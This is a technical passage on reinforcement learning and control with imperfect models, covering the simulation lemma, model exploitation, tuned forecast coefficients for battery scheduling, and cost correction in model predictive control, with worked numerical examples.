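The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. At most a share δ of the probability leads to different next states, whose values differ by at most h, so this adds at most γδh to the difference. If the next state is the same, the models can still disagree about its value, but by no more than E. Therefore

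E ≤ γδh + γE, which gives E ≤ γδh².

This is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced. It also implies that planning with the wrong model loses at most 2E, since the model can overrate the policy it recommends by up to E and underrate the best policy by up to E.

Suppose a machine earns 1 a day and never breaks down, but the planning model gives it a 1% chance each day of breaking down for good.

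| γ | Horizon in days | True value | Value in the planning model | Error | Limit from the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 | 9,990 |

The same 1% mistake reduces the value by 1% at a horizon of two days and by half at a hundred days. In the last row, the lemma's limit is ten times the largest error possible. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual derivation adds a new share δ of misplaced probability at every step, although the same probability can't be misplaced twice. They replace the limit with h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). No smaller limit is possible, because the machine's errors reach this one.

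### A simulator that is wrong in one place

The lemma depends on the largest error anywhere, so it gives no guarantee for a simulator that is perfect except for one completely wrong entry. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) shows that such a simulator can be worthless. Suppose a robot has to get through a wall with one gate to reach a reward, and hitting the wall ends the attempt. The simulator is correct except that it shows solid wall where the gate is. No plan reaches the reward in the simulator, so the robot has to test the wall section by section, as it would without a simulator. For a wall with 1,000 sections, that takes about 500 attempts on average.

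Adding a false gate somewhere else doesn't help. The robot tries it, hits the wall, corrects the simulator, and is left with the version that has no gate.

Jiang's remedy is to require an optimistic simulator, one whose best value is at least the best value in reality, however many of its errors the robot has corrected. A simulator that shows the real gate and several false ones meets this condition. The robot can then follow the simulator's best plan in the real world, stop if it earns about what the simulator predicted, and otherwise correct the entries it has observed often enough and plan again. The number of real attempts depends on the number of wrong entries and the length of the task, but not on the number of states. The robot can't achieve this if it collects data without consulting the simulator.

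The condition matters because planners go where the model predicts high reward. Real experience therefore corrects the model where it is too optimistic, but may never correct it where it is too pessimistic. Planning with a robust Markov decision process, which uses the worst case in every state, is safer on the first attempt, but it could also keep the robot from ever finding the gate.

Jiang concedes that assuming only a few wrong entries may be unrealistic. For a 20-step task and a tolerated loss of a tenth of the maximum reward, an entry counts as correct under the theorem only if it misplaces less than 0.0025% of the probability. Most simulators of physical systems would be wrong nearly everywhere by that standard. Jiang relaxes the standard by counting only errors that change the expected future value.

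### Optimising against a wrong model

A planner tends to steer toward states that its model overrates, which becomes dangerous when there is no real experience to correct the model. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. The robotic fish, for example, learned a fast flutter because its simulator overrated the thrust. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) defines two models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching to the better policy in one model is a mistake in the other.

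For example, a machine has two settings. One never breaks it and the other breaks it with a 1% chance each day, but the planning model swaps them. At γ = 0.99 the planner picks the harmful setting, with a predicted return of 100 and an actual return of 50.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains some policy together with all small changes to it, including random mixtures of actions. On such a set, two models either rank all policies identically or rank at least one pair in opposite orders, unless one of the models values all policies equally. The policies can be pictured as points on a map, with the value under each model as the height of a landscape. If the uphill directions differ at some point, a small step in a suitable direction goes up in one landscape and down in the other, so the models rank the policies at its two ends in opposite orders. If the uphill directions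 agree everywhere, the models rank all policies identically.

If two models give the same values to all policies in some small region of policy space, they give the same values to every policy, because the values are ratios of polynomials in the policy. Two models that give different values to terrible policies therefore also give different values to some nearly optimal ones, so restricting the planner to good policies doesn't avoid the problem.

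The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a reversed pair exists, but the two policies might differ only very slightly in value, and an optimiser may never reach them. The theorem also doesn't cover a rule with one or two parameters to tune, like the canal rule, or a short list of candidates, because neither includes every small change to a policy. A wrong model can rank the policies in these smaller sets correctly, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no general condition that guarantees it.

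They do have a guarantee against large reversals. Suppose that a reversal matters only if each model prefers its own choice by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists among any policies if

h ≤ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

A simpler and slightly stricter rule is h < √(ε/δ). If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability, and the designer tolerates reversals worth one step's maximum reward, planning is safe up to 11 steps ahead. Planning 100 steps ahead requires a model that misplaces at most about 0.01%.

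This limit is exact for the machine with swapped settings, but many models do better. In one of the paper's examples, a model that misplaced up to 14% of the probability still ranked a family of policies correctly at a horizon of ten steps, where the guarantee allowed reversals of up to 5.58. However, a computer search through random models found a pair with a reversal of 4.35, where the guarantee allowed up to 8.52.

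### When looking less far ahead is the mistake

The random problems of the 2015 experiment suit short plans. Each action can lead to any of a random half of the states, so after a few steps the starting state hardly matters. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that how well a low γ works depends partly on how quickly the starting state stops mattering, and that a low γ does harm in some settings.

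*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) separates the reward lost by planning over a short horizon from the reward lost by using a wrong model. The first loss is small if actions barely affect which state comes next, or if all states are worth about the same. For example, an online shop can consider only the next click if today's recommendation doesn't change how customers respond tomorrow.

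In farming, planning less far ahead can earn less. Suppose a farmer can eat a sack of seed now, which is worth 1, or plant it and harvest 3 in six months. A planner with a monthly discount factor γ plants only if 3γ⁶ is more than 1, so it eats the seed if γ is below 0.83. Every average best γ in the experiment was below 0.83. More data won't change this choice, because the planner would make it even with a perfect model of the harvest.

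In the fishery with two competing species, the planning model left out one of the species, and changing the horizon can't fix that. More data can't fully correct a misspecified model either, so the safe planning horizon eventually stops growing as data are added.

Even when a shorter horizon helps, a designer can't always find the best one by shortening it gradually. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the left branch is best when the discount factor γ is low or high, and the right branch is best in between. This happens, for example, if the left branch pays 1 now and 3 three steps later, while the right branch pays 3 after one step. The left branch pays more in total, but a planner with γ between about 0.4 and 0.74 goes right.

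The best simplification depends on the problem. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that a lower γ works best for balancing goals with different timescales. It may be better to blend the estimated probabilities with equal ones when most states lead to most others, and to plan as if some actions will be random when a single mistake could be catastrophic.

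The planning horizon can also vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that learns how fast the model's errors build up around each state and plans further ahead where they build up slowly. In the paper's experiments, the method learned policies considerably faster than the standard methods it was compared against.

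## A battery scheduled from a single forecast and tuned in simulation

If a model may be unreliable about the distant future, a planner can use a shorter horizon, which often helped in the random decision problems. It can also keep the full horizon and weight each hour's forecast differently. Operations researchers Warren Powell and Saeed Ghadimi tried the second approach on a battery connected to an electricity grid, as part of a general argument about where to account for uncertainty.

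Companies often plan as if they knew the future. Airlines schedule crews using expected flight times, and grid operators schedule power stations using one forecast of wind and demand. Academics have criticised this for decades for ignoring uncertainty. Powell and Ghadimi (2022), in *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation*, reply that hardly anyone uses such a model without adjusting it. Drivers follow the navigation system's fastest route but leave early. Hospitals keep extra O-negative blood because any patient can receive it. These adjustments work, but companies rarely have a formal method for choosing how large to make them.

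A *parametric cost function approximation* is an optimisation problem with a few adjustable numbers in its objective or constraints. The planning model contains no uncertainty. The randomness goes into the simulator, where the designer tunes the numbers. A simulator only has to run forwards, so adding a random change of forecast takes a line or two of code. A planner that allowed for the same change would have to consider every form it could take and the best response to each. *Stochastic Optimization with Parametric Cost Function Approximations* (2017) had already argued that a planner that considers one future and a planner that considers many are both policies, so the same simulator can evaluate both.

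### The energy store

A manager has to meet electricity demand every hour using a wind farm, the main grid and a battery. Wind is free but unreliable. In *Stochastic Search for a Parametric Cost Function Approximation* (2022; published in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2024), Ghadimi and Powell note that the output of the wind farms of PJM, an American grid operator, can drop from 5,000 megawatts to 1,000 in an hour or two. The main grid always has power, but its price varies.

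At hour t the manager has a forecast f(t, t′) of the wind energy in each later hour t′. Every hour brings a revision:

f(t+1, t′) = f(t, t′) + ε(t+1, t′),

where ε is random and zero on average. The revisions accumulate. If each is typically 20% of the forecast, a forecast for nine hours ahead will typically be off by about 60%.

Dynamic programming works out the value of every state, which is infeasible here because the state includes the current forecasts. A forecast for each of the next 24 hours adds 24 numbers to the state. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁴ combinations.

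The planner instead solves a *linear programme*, which finds the lowest value of a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers solve these quickly. The unknowns are the energy flows between the wind farm, grid, battery and customers in each hour of the plan. The constraints limit how much energy the battery can hold and how fast it can charge, and they keep the wind energy used in each hour within its forecast. The manager carries out only the first hour of the plan, then solves the programme again an hour later with new forecasts.

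The plain planner treats every forecast as certain. Ghadimi and Powell change one constraint:

wind energy used τ hours ahead ≤ θ(τ) · f(t, t+τ).

A coefficient θ(τ) below 1 makes the planner assume less wind than forecast, so it tends to store more energy, while a coefficient above 1 makes it assume more wind. The coefficients don't make the programme larger or slower to solve. They also tried a single θ for all hours and proposed a two-parameter formula in which the coefficient rises or falls steadily the further ahead the hour is.

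### Two hours by hand

Suppose customers will need 20 megawatt-hours (MWh) next hour and the battery is empty. The wind forecast for next hour is 10 MWh, but the wind will deliver either 4 or 16 MWh, with equal chances. Grid power costs $20 per MWh now and $100 next hour. Energy left over at the end is worth nothing.

The plain planner plans for 10 MWh of wind and buys the other 10 now for $200. Half the time the wind delivers only 4 MWh, and the manager has to buy 6 more at $100 each, so the average total cost is $500. With θ = 0.4, the planner plans for 4 MWh of wind, buys 16 now for $320, and never runs short.

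The discount helps because a shortage costs more than a surplus, a difference that an average forecast doesn't reflect. Buying one more MWh now is worthwhile if its price is below the chance of needing it times the later price, here ½ × $100 = $50. If power costs $60 now, the extra energy isn't worth buying and the best coefficient is 1.6.

| Coefficient | Bought now | Average cost if power costs $20 now | Average cost if power costs $60 now | Average over both kinds of day |
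|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.4 | 16 MWh | $320 | $960 | $640 |
| θ = 1 | 10 MWh | $500 | $900 | $700 |
| θ = 1.6 | 4 MWh | $680 | $840 | $760 |

If both kinds of day are equally common, the best fixed coefficient is 0.4, with an average cost of $640. Using 0.4 on cheap days and 1.6 on expensive ones would lower the average to $580.

### Tuning 23 numbers at once

In the real problem nobody can work out the costs by hand, so a program has to estimate them by simulation. Ghadimi and Powell use a form of *simultaneous perturbation*, a method that James Spall introduced in 1992:

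1. Pick starting values for the coefficients, for example 1 for all 23.
2. Generate a random history of wind and forecast revisions. Run the whole policy through it, solving a linear programme every hour, and add up the cost F(θ).
3. Draw a random number v(τ) from the standard bell curve for each coefficient. Shift all the coefficients at once, each by a small η times its own v(τ), and run the policy again on the same history.
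4. Estimate the slope for each coefficient as v(τ) · [F(θ + ηv) − F(θ)] / η.
5. Average this estimate with earlier ones, move each coefficient a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, and go back to step 2.

One difference in cost can give estimates of all 23 slopes. Suppose there were only two coefficients, with true slopes a and b. For a small η, the difference divided by η is about a·v₁ + b·v₂. Multiplying by v₁ gives a·v₁² + b·v₁v₂, which averages to a because v₁² averages 1 and v₁v₂ averages 0. Shifting the coefficients one at a time would take 24 simulations per estimate instead of two.

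A single estimate is very noisy because b·v₁v₂ is zero only on average, so Ghadimi and Powell average ten estimates per step. They prove that the method converges, but only to a point where the slopes are close to zero, which may not be the best one. Their upper bound on the number of simulations needed grows with the cube of the number of coefficients, so tuning 23 coefficients could take about 12,000 times as many simulations as tuning one.

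### What the tuning gained

Ghadimi and Powell scored each policy by its average over 1,000 simulated histories. With perfect forecasts the best coefficient was 1, because the plain planner's model is then correct. With noisy forecasts the best value moved away from 1. At a noise level of 0.2, tuning a single coefficient gained about $5,000 over the plain planner, and tuning 23 separate ones gained at least $40,000. Most of the benefit came from treating near and distant hours differently.

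Powell and Ghadimi (2022) ran the search from a range of starting points, and most of the tuned policies did 20 to 50% better than the plain planner. The best coefficients all seemed to lie between 0 and 2. In *Reinforcement Learning via Parametric Cost Function Approximation for Multistage Stochastic Programming*, Ghadimi, Perkins and Powell (2020) had also found large gains from both good and bad starting points.

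But a search that always found the best coefficients would give the same gain from every starting point. Ghadimi, Perkins and Powell varied the coefficients two at a time and found ridges along which the result did not change. Powell writes in *The parametric cost function approximation*, a web page about the method, that the surface relating the coefficients to the result seems to have a single peak. If so, the searches probably stopped early, on a ridge or because of noise, and missed some of the possible gain.

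These tests also favour the tuned planner. The same simulator produced the histories for both tuning and scoring, and the tuned planner was compared only with the plain one. Powell complains that supporters of more complex planners never compare them with a properly tuned simple one, but these experiments include no complex planner.

### Planning over many scenarios

The main alternative is *scenario planning*, which researchers call stochastic programming. George Dantzig introduced it in 1955. The planner samples possible futures, perhaps 100 histories of the wind, then looks for a single decision to make now and a separate plan for each future, chosen together to minimize the average cost. With 100 futures, the problem is about 100 times as large as the plain planner's.

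In the two-hour example, scenario planning finds the best answer. Given two possible futures, 4 and 16 MWh, it buys 16 MWh on cheap days and 4 MWh on expensive ones, and gets $580, which no fixed coefficient could reach. Nobody has to guess the form of an adjustment or retune it when prices change.

Powell objects that an exact solution of the scenario model is still not an optimal policy, because the model is an approximation. It uses a sample of futures and a limited horizon, and most versions have only two stages, the decision now and everything afterwards. These versions fit a separate plan exactly to each sampled future, as if the manager will learn the entire future right after the first decision.

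Adding an hour to the example makes this mistake expensive. Customers need the 20 MWh in the third hour, and the manager doesn't learn how strong the wind is until then. Power costs $30 per MWh now, $40 in the second hour and $100 in the third. Four MWh will be needed whatever the wind does, so the scenario planner buys those now for $120. Another 12 will be needed only if the wind is weak. The planner assumes that the manager will know the wind's strength by the second hour and can buy these at $40 only if necessary, for an average of $20 each. Because that is less than $30, the planner delays buying them.

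In the second hour the manager still doesn't know. The planner runs again, correctly compares paying $40 per MWh now with an expected $50 from waiting, and buys the remaining 12 MWh for $480. The total is $600, although the model predicted $360. A planner with a coefficient of 0.4 buys all 16 MWh at the start for $480. The plain planner's average cost is also $600.

A scenario model with a separate stage for every hour would avoid the mistake, but its size grows exponentially with the number of hours. With ten possible outcomes an hour, a six-hour plan has a million branches. Powell writes that even three-stage models are almost always unsolvable.

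### A comparison with limits on shortages

*Managing Risk using Rolling Forecasts in Energy-Limited and Stochastic Energy Systems* (Mortimer and Mieth, 2024) tests both kinds of planner in the same simulator. The system has wind, a battery and a hydrogen fuel cell but no main grid to fall back on, and hydrogen is delivered only every seventh day. Each run covers a year in daily steps. The demand data are real, from a Danish price zone, while the wind is simulated. The scenario planner considered 100 futures at each decision, and the coefficients covered up to seven days ahead. The table gives costs over 1,000 simulated years not used for tuning.

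| Planner | Average cost, in millions of dollars | Cost exceeded in 5% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast, θ = 1 | 128.2 | 231.5 |
| One tuned coefficient, θ = 0.2 | 121.4 | 226.1 |
| 100 scenarios | 121.0 | 227.7 |
| Seven tuned coefficients | 120.1 | 226.3 |

The scenario planner did about 0.3% better on average than the planner with one coefficient, but slightly worse in bad years. It took an average of 82.88 seconds to solve, compared with 0.26 seconds for the one-coefficient planner. With seven coefficients, the simple planner did better than the scenario planner both on average and in bad years, though only by about 1% on average cost.

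The seven coefficients, for one to seven days ahead, were 2.976, 0, 0.717, 0, 0.082, 0 and 1.305. There is no obvious physical reason to roughly triple tomorrow's wind forecast and ignore the next day's. Many different sets of coefficients may score almost equally well, as on the ridges, and the search may have stopped at one of them. This list is harder to explain to an engineer than a single coefficient of 0.2, so tuning can remove one of the main advantages of a simple planner.

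Mortimer and Mieth also tuned the coefficients for reliability. They set a threshold of 7,000 for the year's total shortfall, which is the sum of the megawatts missing each day. Their measure, the *buffered probability of exceedance*, is the share of years, counted from the worst, whose shortfalls average exactly the threshold. If the worst 7 years in 100 average 7,000, it is 7%. Tuning for cost alone gave 20%. Tuning for reliability lowered it to 7.09% and raised the average cost from 120.1 to 124.7 million. This changed only the score in the simulator, so the planner's linear programme stayed the same. Adding the limit to a scenario planner would require extra variables and constraints for every scenario.

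### From simulation to a working grid

All these gains come from simulations. The basic idea came from watching grid operators plan the next day's generation so that the power stays on if the largest generators fail, according to an article from INFORMS (2026), the operations research society.

Slides from EPOC, an electricity research group in New Zealand, list three problems with the forecast-based planners that electricity markets use today. The planners ignore uncertainty, they can fail to prepare for anything beyond their horizon, and the operator's demand forecast influences prices. Tuned coefficients address the first problem but could make the third worse, because an operator that planned for a fifth of the forecast wind would presumably change what every generator earns.

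A separate set of slides from EPOC deals with the horizon, or how far ahead the planner looks. A planner with a two-hour horizon gives no value to energy left in the battery after that, so it tends to empty it. The researchers gave leftover energy a value and tuned that value, in one version separately for each hour of the day. In simplified systems with a lot of storage, short horizons then performed about as well as long ones. They also calculated the slopes by differentiating through the linear programmes, which gives unbiased estimates and takes little more computation than running the simulation.

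EPOC adjusted the value of stored energy, while Powell and Ghadimi adjusted the forecasts. They also suggest setting a minimum and a maximum level for the battery, so that it always has some reserve and some room to store energy from a gust. A person has to choose the form of the adjustment, and tuning can find only the best policy of that form. Theorists have proved that some tuned planners with a wrong model can be exactly optimal, but only if the adjustment is flexible enough.

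The simulator may also be wrong. Powell writes that tuning guarantees a result at least as good as the plain planner's, but that guarantee can hold only in the simulator. In the two-hour example, suppose that forecasts have improved since the tuning, and the wind now delivers 8 or 12 MWh instead of 4 or 16. On cheap days the tuned planner still buys 16 MWh for $320. The plain planner buys 10 MWh and falls 2 MWh short half the time, for an average cost of $300. A scenario planner that still used the old futures would make the same mistake as the tuned one.

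Powell and Ghadimi accept that in many settings designers will have no simulator they trust, and they suggest tuning the coefficients in the field. That avoids simulator errors, but testing each day of operation takes a full day, and the results affect customers.

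## A predictive controller with a wrong model that still acts optimally

The battery planner uses *model predictive control* (MPC). At each step, the controller measures the state, uses its planning model to find the lowest-cost sequence of actions over the next N steps, and applies only the first action. Because the plan stops after N steps, the designer adds a *terminal cost*, an estimate of the total future cost from the plan's last state. The plan must also satisfy constraints, such as a maximum water temperature.

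If the model is exact and the terminal cost is the true value function, the first action of every plan is optimal. When the model is wrong, engineers usually try to fit it better. Researchers who optimise chemical plants instead left models of the wrong form alone and adjusted the cost. *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning* (Gros and Zanon, 2019; NMPC is MPC with a nonlinear model) proved that, in principle, adjusting the cost can make the controller optimal even with a wrong model.

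### Correcting the cost

V*(s) is the lowest total future cost that the real system allows from state s, and Q*(s,a) is the total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. V*(s) is the minimum of Q*(s,a) over all actions a, so the difference Q*(s,a) − V*(s) is the extra cost of taking action a instead of the best action. This difference is zero when a is optimal and positive otherwise.

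Let f(s,a) be the next state that the wrong model predicts, and γ the discount factor. Gros and Zanon use V* as the terminal cost and replace the cost of each planned step with

Q*(s,a) − γV*(f(s,a)).

A plan that starts in s₀ and passes through the predicted states s₁, s₂, ..., s_N then has the total cost

[Q*(s₀,a₀) − γV*(s₁)] + γ[Q*(s₁,a₁) − γV*(s₂)] + ... + γᴺV*(s_N).

The −γV*(s₁) from the first bracket combines with the γQ*(s₁,a₁) from the next one to give γ times the waste of action a₁. The same happens at every later step, and the last leftover term cancels the terminal cost. The total is

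Q*(s₀,a₀) + γ·[waste of a₁] + γ²·[waste of a₂] + ... + γᴺ⁻¹·[waste of the last action].

The planner can make every waste term zero by choosing the best action in each predicted state. That leaves Q*(s₀,a₀), so the plan with the lowest total starts with the action that is optimal for the real system. The model determines only the states at which the waste terms are evaluated, and the best action makes them zero in any state. The proof also holds when the real system has random disturbances and the planning model has none.

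Gros and Zanon's small example can be read as the canal with a penalty for moving the gate. The cost is x² + 2u² per step, without discounting. The best rule removes half the excess at each step, and its total cost is V*(x) = 2x², or 200 from 10 cm. Now suppose the planning model is f(x,u) = 2x + u, which wrongly doubles the excess at every step before the gate acts. With the original cost per step and the correct terminal cost, a one-step plan from 10 cm minimises 100 + 2u² + 2(20 + u)² and removes all 10 cm. The total cost in the real canal is then 300 instead of 200.

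The corrected cost is

x² + 2u² + 2(x + u)² − 2(2x + u)² = −5x² − 4xu + 2u².

The best two-step plan under this cost looks like this:

| Step | Level in the model | Planned action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | −5 | −250 |
| Next | 15 | −7.5 | −562.5 |
| End of plan | 22.5 | | 1,012.5 |

The total of 200 and the action of −5 are both exactly right, but the model wrongly predicts that the level will rise to 22.5 cm, when it actually falls to 2.5 cm.

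### When the correction breaks down

The proof assumes that V* is finite in every state the model predicts under the best policy. A designer can enforce a hard limit, such as the top of the canal bank, by assigning an infinite cost to exceeding it. If the model predicts that water will go over the bank even under the best policy, the sums contain infinities and the proof doesn't apply.

In the example, the terminal cost also has to be almost exact. Under the best rule, the model's level grows by half at every step, so an error in the terminal cost more than doubles with each step of the plan. If the terminal cost is 2.1x² instead of 2x², a ten-step plan removes 132% of the excess. If it is 1.9x², a plan of five or more steps has no optimal solution, because more and more extreme actions keep lowering the predicted cost. Gros and Zanon show that with no terminal cost and an infinite horizon,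 the standard solution removes four thirds of the excess. In the real canal, this results in a cost more than two and a half times the optimum.

This problem disappears if the best policy is also stable in the model. The model f(x,u) = x + 0.5u is also wrong, but under the best policy its level shrinks by a quarter at each step, and an error in the terminal cost shrinks by almost half. A designer who expects to adjust the cost should therefore prefer a model that is stable under good control, even if another model predicts slightly better.

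### Learning the cost from experience

The corrected cost contains Q* and V*, but anyone who knew Q* could choose the action with the lowest Q* without a planner. Gros and Zanon accept this, and say that in most practical problems no reasonable formula for the cost will match the corrected one exactly. They take the theorem as a reason to make parts of the planner adjustable and tune them based on results. The coefficients on the battery's wind forecasts were parameters of this kind. Here the parameters, θ, can be in the cost, the terminal cost, the constraints and the model itself.

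They tune θ by *Q-learning*, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Write Q_θ(s,a) for the total cost of the planner's best plan that starts with action a, and V_θ(s) for the cost of its best plan overall. One update goes like this:

1. Solve the plan from state s, apply its first action a, and note the predicted total Q_θ(s,a).
2. Observe the real cost L of that step and the real next state s′.
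3. Solve the plan from s′ to get V_θ(s′).
4. Compute the surprise τ = L + γV_θ(s′) − Q_θ(s,a).
5. Change θ by α·τ·∂Q_θ(s,a)/∂θ, where α is a small step size.

The derivative in the last step takes almost no computation because the program can differentiate the cost formula with the plan held fixed. The plan already minimizes the cost, so a tiny change in it has no first-order effect on the total.

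Suppose the canal planner, still with the wrong model and a one-step plan, has the correct −5x² and 2u² but must learn the coefficient θ of xu. It starts at θ = 0. From 10 cm it removes all 10 cm and predicts a total of −500 + 200 + 200 = −100. The step actually costs 300 and leaves the level at zero, so the surprise is 300 − (−100) = 400. The derivative of the total with respect to θ is xu = −100. With α = 0.00001, θ becomes −0.4, and from 10 cm the planner now removes 9.5 cm. Further updates move θ towards −4, where the planner removes half the level.

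The method can also get stuck. Suppose the planner has to learn the coefficient of x² as well, and reaches −1 for it while θ is 0. It still removes the whole excess, which is the wrong rule, but it now predicts a total of 300 from 10 cm, and the actual total is 300. The surprise is zero from every level, so the planner learns nothing more. Only an occasional random action, like the test signals on the canal, would reveal the mistake.

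Gros and Zanon point out that a close fit to Q* doesn't guarantee a good policy, and that Q-learning may stop at suboptimal parameters. They suggest methods that follow the gradient of the policy's real cost instead. An engineer who doesn't want a live controller to change at every step can update a copy, check it, and install it later.

### The original experiments

Gros and Zanon first tested their method on a simulated system with two state variables, where the controller had to hold the first variable at its lower limit of zero. The controller planned ten steps ahead using a model with wrong coefficients. The model also ignored a random push of up to 0.1 per step that drove the first variable below the limit, where each unit of violation added a penalty of 100. At first the controller broke the limit often. Learning reduced the violations, mainly by adding a constant to the model's predictions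 and a linear term to the cost function. The model's coefficients changed but did not approach the real ones. When Gros and Zanon froze the model and let learning adjust only the other parameters, it mostly tightened the limits, and the controller performed worse.

The other test used a standard simulated evaporator, which has to keep its product's concentration at 25% or more while spending as little as possible on energy. The planning model treated the inflow's concentration and several temperatures and flows as constant, but they varied randomly in the simulated plant. Running the plant cost about 7% less with the learned controller than with one tuned by an established method on the planning model. The learned controller kept the concentration higher, leaving a margin above the 25% limit. When the simulated plant matched the planning model exactly, learning left the parameters almost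 unchanged, as it should.

Both tests are small simulations, and the results depended on the starting point. When learning started from a crude initial cost, the evaporator's parameters had still not settled after 100,000 steps, although performance had improved. The comparison controller ignored uncertainty, so any sensible safety margin might have produced part of the 7%.

### Repairing a controller while it runs

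*Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that starts learning only when it begins to perform badly. The example is a district heating network in which one station sends hot water to five groups of consumers. The planning model is a neural network fitted to operating data, and the simulator is a detailed physical model. Every five minutes, the controller plans the supply temperature for the next six hours.

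To decide when performance is bad, they compute eight features over 12-hour windows, namely the mean and variance of efficiency, cost, broken limits and total demand. They collect these features into a list z and compare it with 35 days of satisfactory operation:

T² = (z − m)′ Σ⁻¹ (z − m),

where m is the average of z over those days and Σ describes how the features vary together. A high cost on a cold day raises T² less than the same cost on a mild day. The alarm level is 15.51, which bell-curve data would exceed 5% of the time. The real features don't follow a bell curve exactly, so this level is a rule of thumb. The bluefin scientists' check for exceptional circumstances did the same job with less machinery.

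After three days, Mallick and colleagues made one of three changes to the simulated network: the water left the station one degree cooler than ordered, demand moved slightly outside the range in the training data, or demand moved far outside it. Once T² had stayed too high for three days, Q-learning began to adjust safety margins on the limits and extra terms in the cost function, without changing the neural network.

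That was enough for the cooler water and the slight shift in demand, and T² stayed below the alarm level after eight days. The controller became more cautious and held temperatures steadier, but it was slightly less efficient. For the large shift in demand, adjusting the cost function failed. The scheme then refitted the neural network to new data and reset the extra terms to zero, which restored acceptable performance.

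According to the theorem, some cost function would have worked even with the badly wrong model. But when the model is very wrong, the corrected cost is a complicated function of the whole state, which a handful of penalties and margins can't imitate. Refitting the model requires varied data, and an operator may have to disturb the network to collect it, so it makes sense to try adjusting the penalties and margins first.

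### What the model is still for

If a suitable cost can make up for the errors in any model, why should the controller have a model at all? Gros and Zanon treat the planner as a formula with adjustable parameters that turns a state into an action and a predicted cost, as an alternative to a neural network. A network would do that without solving an optimisation problem at every step.

Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies*, defend the planner on the grounds that engineers can build physical laws into its model and safety limits into its constraints, which leaves fewer parameters to learn. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), reports that engineers use MPC where measurements are scarce and expensive and a manageable model exists, and reinforcement learning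 where they can generate plenty of data. The evaporator results support this, because learning was much quicker when it started from a controller already designed well around the model.

A planner that respects a temperature limit in its plan can still break it in the real process, because the model is wrong. Gros and Zanon also prove stability only for the model's predictions and leave the real process to later work. Q-learning can't handle infinite penalties, because a single violation would make the error it learns from infinite, so they replace the hard limits with large finite penalties. For limits that the system must never break, they recommend a robust version of MPC that plans against several models at once.

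The corrected canal cost, −5x² − 4xu + 2u², is also hard to interpret because it rewards the planner for being far from the target. Gros and Zanon have a partial remedy. One can add any function λ(s) to the cost of each planned step and subtract γλ(f(s,a)). These terms cancel from one step to the next, just as V* did, so the planner's choices stay the same once the terminal cost has been adjusted to match. If the best policy is stable in the model, some λ makes the cost of every step positive, with its minimum at the point where the system should settle. The learner for the evaporator used this freedom.

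The model probably matters most in states the learner hasn't visited. Learning corrects the cost where there is experience, but elsewhere the controller relies on the model and on extrapolating the fitted cost formula. In those states, a physical model is more likely to be roughly right than a formula fitted to other states. The district heating results fit this view, although three simulated cases are weak evidence.

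### Models that need no corrected cost

Some wrong models give optimal plans with the ordinary cost. Anand, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues (2024), in *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control*, work out which ones, for a planner that uses V* as its terminal cost. It is enough that

E[V*(next state)] − V*(f(s,a))

is the same number for every state and action, where E is the average over what really happens. The model then has to predict a state that is as costly as the real outcomes are on average, give or take a constant. It doesn't have to predict a likely state, or even a possible one.

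The paper's exact condition is looser. It compares the waste of each action, as computed from the model, with the true waste. The model's best actions are the truly best ones if and only if the model's waste always lies between two increasing functions of the true waste, both of which are zero at zero. So the model may misjudge how bad the bad actions are, as long as it gives zero waste to the best actions and to no others. The condition uses only one-step predictions.

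Models are usually fitted to predict the average next state. In the canal with random waves of variance σ², the average future cost is 2(x + u)² + 2σ², and a model that predicts the average next state gives 2(x + u)². The difference doesn't depend on u, so planning with this model still gives the optimal action. This is why certainty equivalence is optimal for such systems.

Now suppose the gate jams half the time and otherwise moves twice the ordered amount. On average it moves the ordered amount, so the best-fitting model is still x + u, and a planner using that model removes half the excess. But a larger order now makes the outcome more uncertain, as in Brainard's argument for cautious interest-rate policy. The best rule therefore removes only 37% of the excess. Starting from 10 cm, its cost is 273, compared with 300 for the rule that removes half.

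A planner with the ordinary cost finds the 37% rule if its model is x + 2u, in which the gate always moves twice the ordered amount. This model's mean squared prediction error is twice that of the average model. A designer who compared the two models' prediction errors on past records would therefore choose the average model, which leads to worse plans.

Anand and colleagues add that the average model is at least locally optimal in two kinds of problem. In the first, the dynamics and cost are smooth and the best policy keeps the system in a narrow region. In the second, the system has to follow a target, with smooth dynamics, bounded disturbances and a squared cost. Many industrial control problems roughly fit one of these descriptions, which may be why fitting models to data has worked so well in engineering. Problems with sharp limits or sudden switches fit neither. *All AI Models are Wrong,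 but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about AI models that predict how a system will behave.

### Fitting the model to its use

Reinforcement learning researchers call the gap between predicting well and planning well *objective mismatch*, a term from a 2020 paper by Lambert and colleagues. Designers train the model to minimize prediction error, then judge it by the rewards the planner obtains.

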